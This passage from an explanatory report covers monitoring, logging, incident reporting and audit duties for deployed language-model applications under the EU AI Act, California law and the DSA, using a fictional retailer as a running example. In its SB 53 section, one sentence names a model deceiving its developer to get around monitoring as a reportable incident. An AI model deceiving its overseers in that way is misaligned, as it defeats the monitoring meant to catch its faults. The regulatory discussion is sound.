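Comparing failure counts across companies would not settle the question either, because a team that reads 500 traces a week will record more failures than one that reads none, even if its application is safer. Companies may also monitor most closely where mistakes are most dangerous. A convincing study would introduce the same monitoring in some applications before others, in random order, and measure harm the same way in both groups. For retailers, it could count customers who lost money because of a false promise, using refund disputes rather than the traces the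 monitoring team reads.

### Monitoring shared capabilities

A company often uses one model for several tasks. Brackwell's model might also summarise chats for support staff, reviews for the purchasing department and complaints for suppliers. Companies usually monitor each task separately. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the capability they share, such as summarising or translating.

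Language models and older medical software can become less reliable for different reasons. A traditional system that predicts sepsis, for example, learns from data about one patient population and becomes less accurate as that population changes. Hospitals therefore expect each system to decline and monitor it separately. A general language model isn't trained for a single task or population, so a change in patients doesn't necessarily make it worse. Its problems may instead come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way people use it, and one weakness can affect many tasks at once.

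Kellogg and colleagues list eight groups of capabilities and nine aspects to monitor, including accuracy, tone and differences between groups of patients. Automated checks would screen the outputs, and people would review the flagged cases. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and instructions for patients. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to stand out. Looking at the three tasks together shows that the omissions occur when the input is very long, and shortening the input solves the problem in all three.

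A calculation shows when combining helps. Suppose Brackwell reviews 200 summaries a month from each of its three summarising tasks, and 1% normally omit something important. With separate charts, six omissions in any one task trigger an alarm. With a combined chart, 11 in total do. The chance of an alarm in a given month is then about:

| What happens | Separate charts | Combined chart |
|---|---|---|
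| No change | 5% | 4% |
| Omissions double in all three tasks | 52% | 65% |
| Omissions triple in one task only | 57% | 42% |

The combined chart is better at detecting a shared fault and worse at detecting a fault in one task. With dozens of tasks, both effects would be larger. Whether to use it therefore depends mainly on how often faults are shared. The outdated returns page was a fault in one application's documents, and better monitoring of summaries across the company would not have found it.

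The evidence gives some reason for caution about shared capabilities. The graders that Norman and colleagues tested all did the same general task, judging answers, yet some did well on one benchmark and poorly on another. The extraction and citation tests also showed that the same prompt change can improve performance on one task and harm it on another. Neither result comes from a test of Kellogg and colleagues' proposal, and they have not published a trial of it. They accept that very risky tasks, such as recommending treatment without a clinician's review, still need individual monitoring, and that one fix may not work for every task.

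A company with many applications could compare the two approaches on the same stored traces. It would need a record of real past faults, some planted ones, and the same number of human review hours for each approach. Capability-based monitoring would have the stronger case if it found more of the serious faults, or found them sooner, without raising more false alarms. The company should also check how often a repair for one task worked in the others, since shared repairs are one of the main benefits that Kellogg and colleagues expect.

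## Legal duties and the records that compliance tools produce

Regulators and courts depend on the owner's records to learn how an application behaved in the past. Compliance tools store these records, control who can read or delete them, and link each legal duty to a check and evidence.

### What compliance tools do

Large companies archive their email, search it for lawsuits and run data-loss software that looks for confidential information leaving the business. These systems don't cover chatbot conversations unless someone connects them. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise that supplies time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files and users, which other firms' archive and data-loss products can collect. Anthropic announced a similar interface for Claude in August 2025 that gives companies continuous access to usage data and content and lets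 them delete selected content.

If a Brackwell employee pastes 300 customers' addresses into ChatGPT, the data-loss software collects the conversation a few minutes later, detects the addresses and alerts the security team, which deletes the conversation. By then the provider has received the data, so preventing the leak would require a check in the browser or on the company's network. An employee who uses a personal account leaves no record in the company's workspace. These interfaces also cover only the provider's own chat products. Brackwell's customer assistant calls a model through an API, so Brackwell has to send the assistant's traces to the archive itself.

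Many tools redact personal data before reviewers see a conversation. If the software finds 98% of personal details and a conversation contains five, it has about a 90% chance of finding all five (0.98⁵). About one in ten such conversations would still contain personal data after redaction, so Brackwell needs to restrict access to redacted text too.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. The software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, for each record from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

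hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so Brackwell should send the latest one to an outside party every day. The chain does not help detect conversations that were never logged, which was the problem with Anthropic's contractor traffic.

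Removing text from such a log would break the chain. To honor a customer's right to have a conversation deleted, Brackwell can log only a fingerprint computed from the text and a secret random number, and store the text and the number elsewhere. The chain can still be verified after Brackwell deletes both. Without the random number, someone could recover a short text, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possibility.

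### Which applications the EU's high-risk rules cover

The EU AI Act has the most detailed monitoring duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products, listed in Annex I, or uses in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put chatbots and AI companions in a separate group with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Other systems have no obligations under the Act's risk categories, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that they made up 85% of the total.

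Brackwell's returns assistant therefore has to identify itself as AI, but the Act doesn't require Brackwell to monitor its answers. Consumer and data protection law still apply to it.

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on its technology. If Brackwell ranked job applicants with the same language model, the system would probably be high-risk. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can count as high-risk when it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile applicants. A tool that only converts CVs to one format might therefore be exempt. The draft guidelines give examples of systems that are high-risk, not high-risk, and exempt, according to Data Protection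 Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A provider that uses the exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system.

A company can also become a provider without intending to. If Brackwell set up a general chatbot to screen applicants, it would change the system's intended purpose, and the provider's duties would pass to Brackwell.

Monitoring is also important for some systems outside the high-risk group, because since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, the provider of a general image generator breaks this rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.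 These safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported, so a provider that ignored users' reports would find it hard to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

### The duty to monitor after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run post-market monitoring, the legal term for collecting and analysing data on a system after release. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, to consider how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the data can come from deployers or other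 sources.

The provider also needs a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission was to set a binding template for this plan. The 2026 amendment removed that power and instead requires guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union says it made the change so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but plans may then be harder to compare. For example, if one vendor measured how often employers overrule its rankings and another counted complaints, a regulator could not tell from those two numbers which product was worse.

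A provider that already monitors a product under certain other EU laws can add the AI elements to its existing system if doing so gives equivalent protection. Banks and insurers have a similar option for some uses.

### When the duties begin

The amendment also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five countries with a fully notified contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

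The start date for monitoring and incident reports is less clear. The amendment delayed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats both articles as already in force for providers of some regulated products. The Commission's answers give the later dates for obligations on high-risk systems in general. The later dates make more sense, because the delayed part contains both the rule that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. But the wording leaves some doubt, and a vendor loses little by having an incident procedure ready early.

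Older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A hiring product first sold in November 2027, for example, would qualify. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The recital explaining the exemption leaves open whether a new model or system prompt counts as a significant change. This will matter a great deal for applications built on language models, because providers retire models within a few years and sometimes within months.

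### What deployers must do, and when to report an incident

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum for logs under their control. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the relevant authority, and stop using the system.

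A serious incident leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring assistant is most likely to cause a breach of these laws, through discrimination. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities.

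The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the deadlines:

| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

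These are maximum deadlines, and the provider must report sooner if it has established a likely causal link. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for the cause. A quick rollback, the best-supported remedy in the companies' post-mortems, could have that effect. A provider should therefore save the faulty version, with its system prompt and document index, and inform the authority before restoring the earlier version.

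The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. It had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable in summer 2026.

### A worked example: the hiring assistant

Suppose Brackwell buys an assistant that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor is the provider and Brackwell is the deployer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies could divide the work like this:

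| Duty | Data needed | Check | Owner | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system after release | Rankings, hiring outcomes and complaints from all employers | Compare shortlisting rates between groups; have people re-rank a random sample | Vendor's monitoring lead | Monitoring plan, dated results and the decisions that followed |
| Human oversight | Each ranking and the recruiter's decision | Add known bad rankings and count how many the recruiter corrects | Brackwell's head of recruitment | Names, training records, written authority to overrule, test results |
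| Suitable input data | Job descriptions and CVs as the assistant received them | Look for missing pages and outdated job descriptions in a sample | Recruiter for each vacancy | Completed sample sheet |
| Monitor use and report risks | Overruled rankings, complaints, software versions | Compare with the limits in the vendor's instructions each week | Brackwell's system owner | Alerts, messages to the vendor and the replies |
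| Keep logs for at least six months | Automatic logs | Retrieve a randomly chosen application from five months ago | Brackwell's IT manager | Retention setting and the retrieved record |
| Tell applicants about the system | Notice text and application times | Match every application to a notice | Brackwell's recruitment team | Copy of the notice, with the dates it was in use |
| Report serious incidents | Time of discovery, people affected, likely cause | Rehearse with an invented case and time the first report | Vendor's legal team | Incident file, report and the authority's receipt |

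If existing staff can apply for the jobs, Brackwell also has to inform them and their representatives before it starts using the assistant.

Companies most often leave out the checks. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also finds that most mid-sized companies have a log retention policy, but many can't show that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

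Six months of logs may also be too little to detect discrimination. In an invented case, the assistant shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women with similar qualifications. A reviewer couldn't see this in any single trace, because each rejection can look reasonable. By the formula for A/B tests, Brackwell would need about 860 applicants of each sex to have a good chance of detecting the gap. With 100 men and 100 women applying each month, that would take almost nine months. If Brackwell kept logs only for the legal minimum, it would already have deleted almost three months of them.

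Brackwell could solve this by keeping a small table of outcomes for longer than it keeps the CVs. The vendor is in a better position, because ten employers of Brackwell's size would supply enough applicants in under a month. Pooled data would hide a problem that affected only one employer, such as a badly written job description, so both companies need to check the outcomes.

Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

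### Reports under other laws

Several other laws require companies to report on their monitoring. In California, SB 243 covers companion chatbots and SB 53 covers the most advanced models. Both have applied since January 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry or store what users post.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
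| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services; procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from 1 July 2027 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
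| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| DSA | Online intermediaries, except small firms | Content moderation | The public | Yearly, or every six months for very large platforms and search engines |

SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes chatbots used only for customer service, such as Brackwell's assistant. Operators of covered chatbots must have and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

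The required count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 5,000 referrals may have reached nearly everyone at risk or only a tenth of them. A company that makes its classifier more sensitive will also report more referrals, although its users are no worse off. The count would be easier to interpret alongside an estimate of recall, which the law doesn't require.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The law addresses dangerous models rather than dangerous users, so it would not determine when a company should tell the police about a threat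 in a chat.

The DSA requires companies to report publicly on how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Reports published since early 2026 use common templates, which makes them easier to compare. But accuracy can be a poor measure when violations are rare. Brackwell's threat classifier would be 99% accurate, although only 8% of its flags are correct.

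The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a poor fit for private chats with an assistant, because the answers aren't published to other users. But EU lawmakers expect some AI systems to qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or to be built into them. For those systems, the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits are the starting point for supervision.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

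Investigators want complete logs for as long as possible, while EU data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. Both aims protect users. Suppose Brackwell deletes conversations after 90 days. If the consumer authority asks in the spring about false promises its assistant made in October, Brackwell can't check what the assistant said. If Brackwell instead kept every chat for five years, a thief or a careless employee could expose far more about its customers.

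A court can override a company's deletion policy, as happened in *The New York Times* v. *OpenAI*. The newspaper sued in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, since it might be evidence of how users obtained the newspaper's content. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them for most consumers and many API customers. It objected that the order made it break its privacy commitments to people who had no part in the case.

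The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved. That November, the magistrate judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The newspaper had a reasonable concern, because evidence deleted during a lawsuit can't be recovered. OpenAI's users also had a reasonable complaint, since many had deleted chats so that nobody could read them later. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. Not storing a conversation protects it better than promising to delete it, because a company can't preserve data it never kept. However, not storing conversations also leaves less evidence if the application harms someone.

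Much of the conflict concerns the full text, and companies can keep different parts of a trace for different periods. Brackwell could delete the text after 90 days but keep the date, software versions, filter scores and names of the retrieved pages for two years. If it opened an investigation, it would keep the affected conversations until the case closed. In the spring, it could tell the authority which conversations had used the old returns page and when it removed the page. It could not show exactly what the assistant had promised in each conversation unless it had saved the text when it found the error. The remaining record could still identify someone if Brackwell linked it to an order number, so it needs a deletion date too.

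### Self-reporting and outside audit

Most of these laws rely on companies to report their own problems. This is sensible because the company has the traces, knows how the application works and can act within hours, while outsiders would have to read large numbers of private chats. Companies may also be more open if a report does not count against them. The Commission does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

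The company decides what to look for and what counts as an incident, which weakens these duties. If a deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of a problem, the company has an incentive not to look. A vendor that never compared shortlisting rates might never have to report discrimination. Article 72 should reduce this incentive by making active monitoring a duty in itself, but an authority can enforce it only by checking whether the monitoring took place and was good enough to find the problem.

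An outside auditor has less reason than the company to overlook bad results and can examine cases the company never flagged. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. SB 53 does not require an audit, but it requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and protects employees who report serious dangers. Authorities can also question companies directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

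The company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. An annual audit can miss short-lived faults like those in Claude Code, which lasted between four and 34 days. An auditor who starts from the company's list of incidents can confirm that the company handled them well without learning how many the list leaves out.

A random sample addresses the last problem. In a hypothetical audit, the vendor of the hiring assistant has recorded 40 incidents. The auditor draws a random sample of all rankings, judges them without seeing the vendor's list and finds 20 incidents, of which 12 are on the list. The vendor's recall is therefore about 60%, and the true total is about 67. With only 20 cases, recall could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the total could be between 49 and 111. This range is wide, but it is much more informative than the vendor's count alone.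 If the auditor had searched the complaints instead, the estimated recall would probably be too high, because the vendor would have found many of its incidents there too.

Self-reporting and audits are therefore partly complementary, because a company has to report first when hours matter and an outsider has to check the cases it did not report. It is harder to decide who pays for the audits and how much private conversation the auditor may read. A sample of a few hundred cases, with personal details removed, would intrude less on privacy than the 20 million chats in the OpenAI case.

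A complete, unaltered record can show which version answered, which documents it used, what it wrote and who approved the result, but not whether the answer was true or whether the approver checked it carefully. If a recruiter approves 200 rankings in 20 minutes, the log contains 200 approvals with names and times, even though she spent an average of six seconds on each. The trace of the kettle conversation was also complete, but nobody knew the answer was wrong until someone compared it with the current policy.
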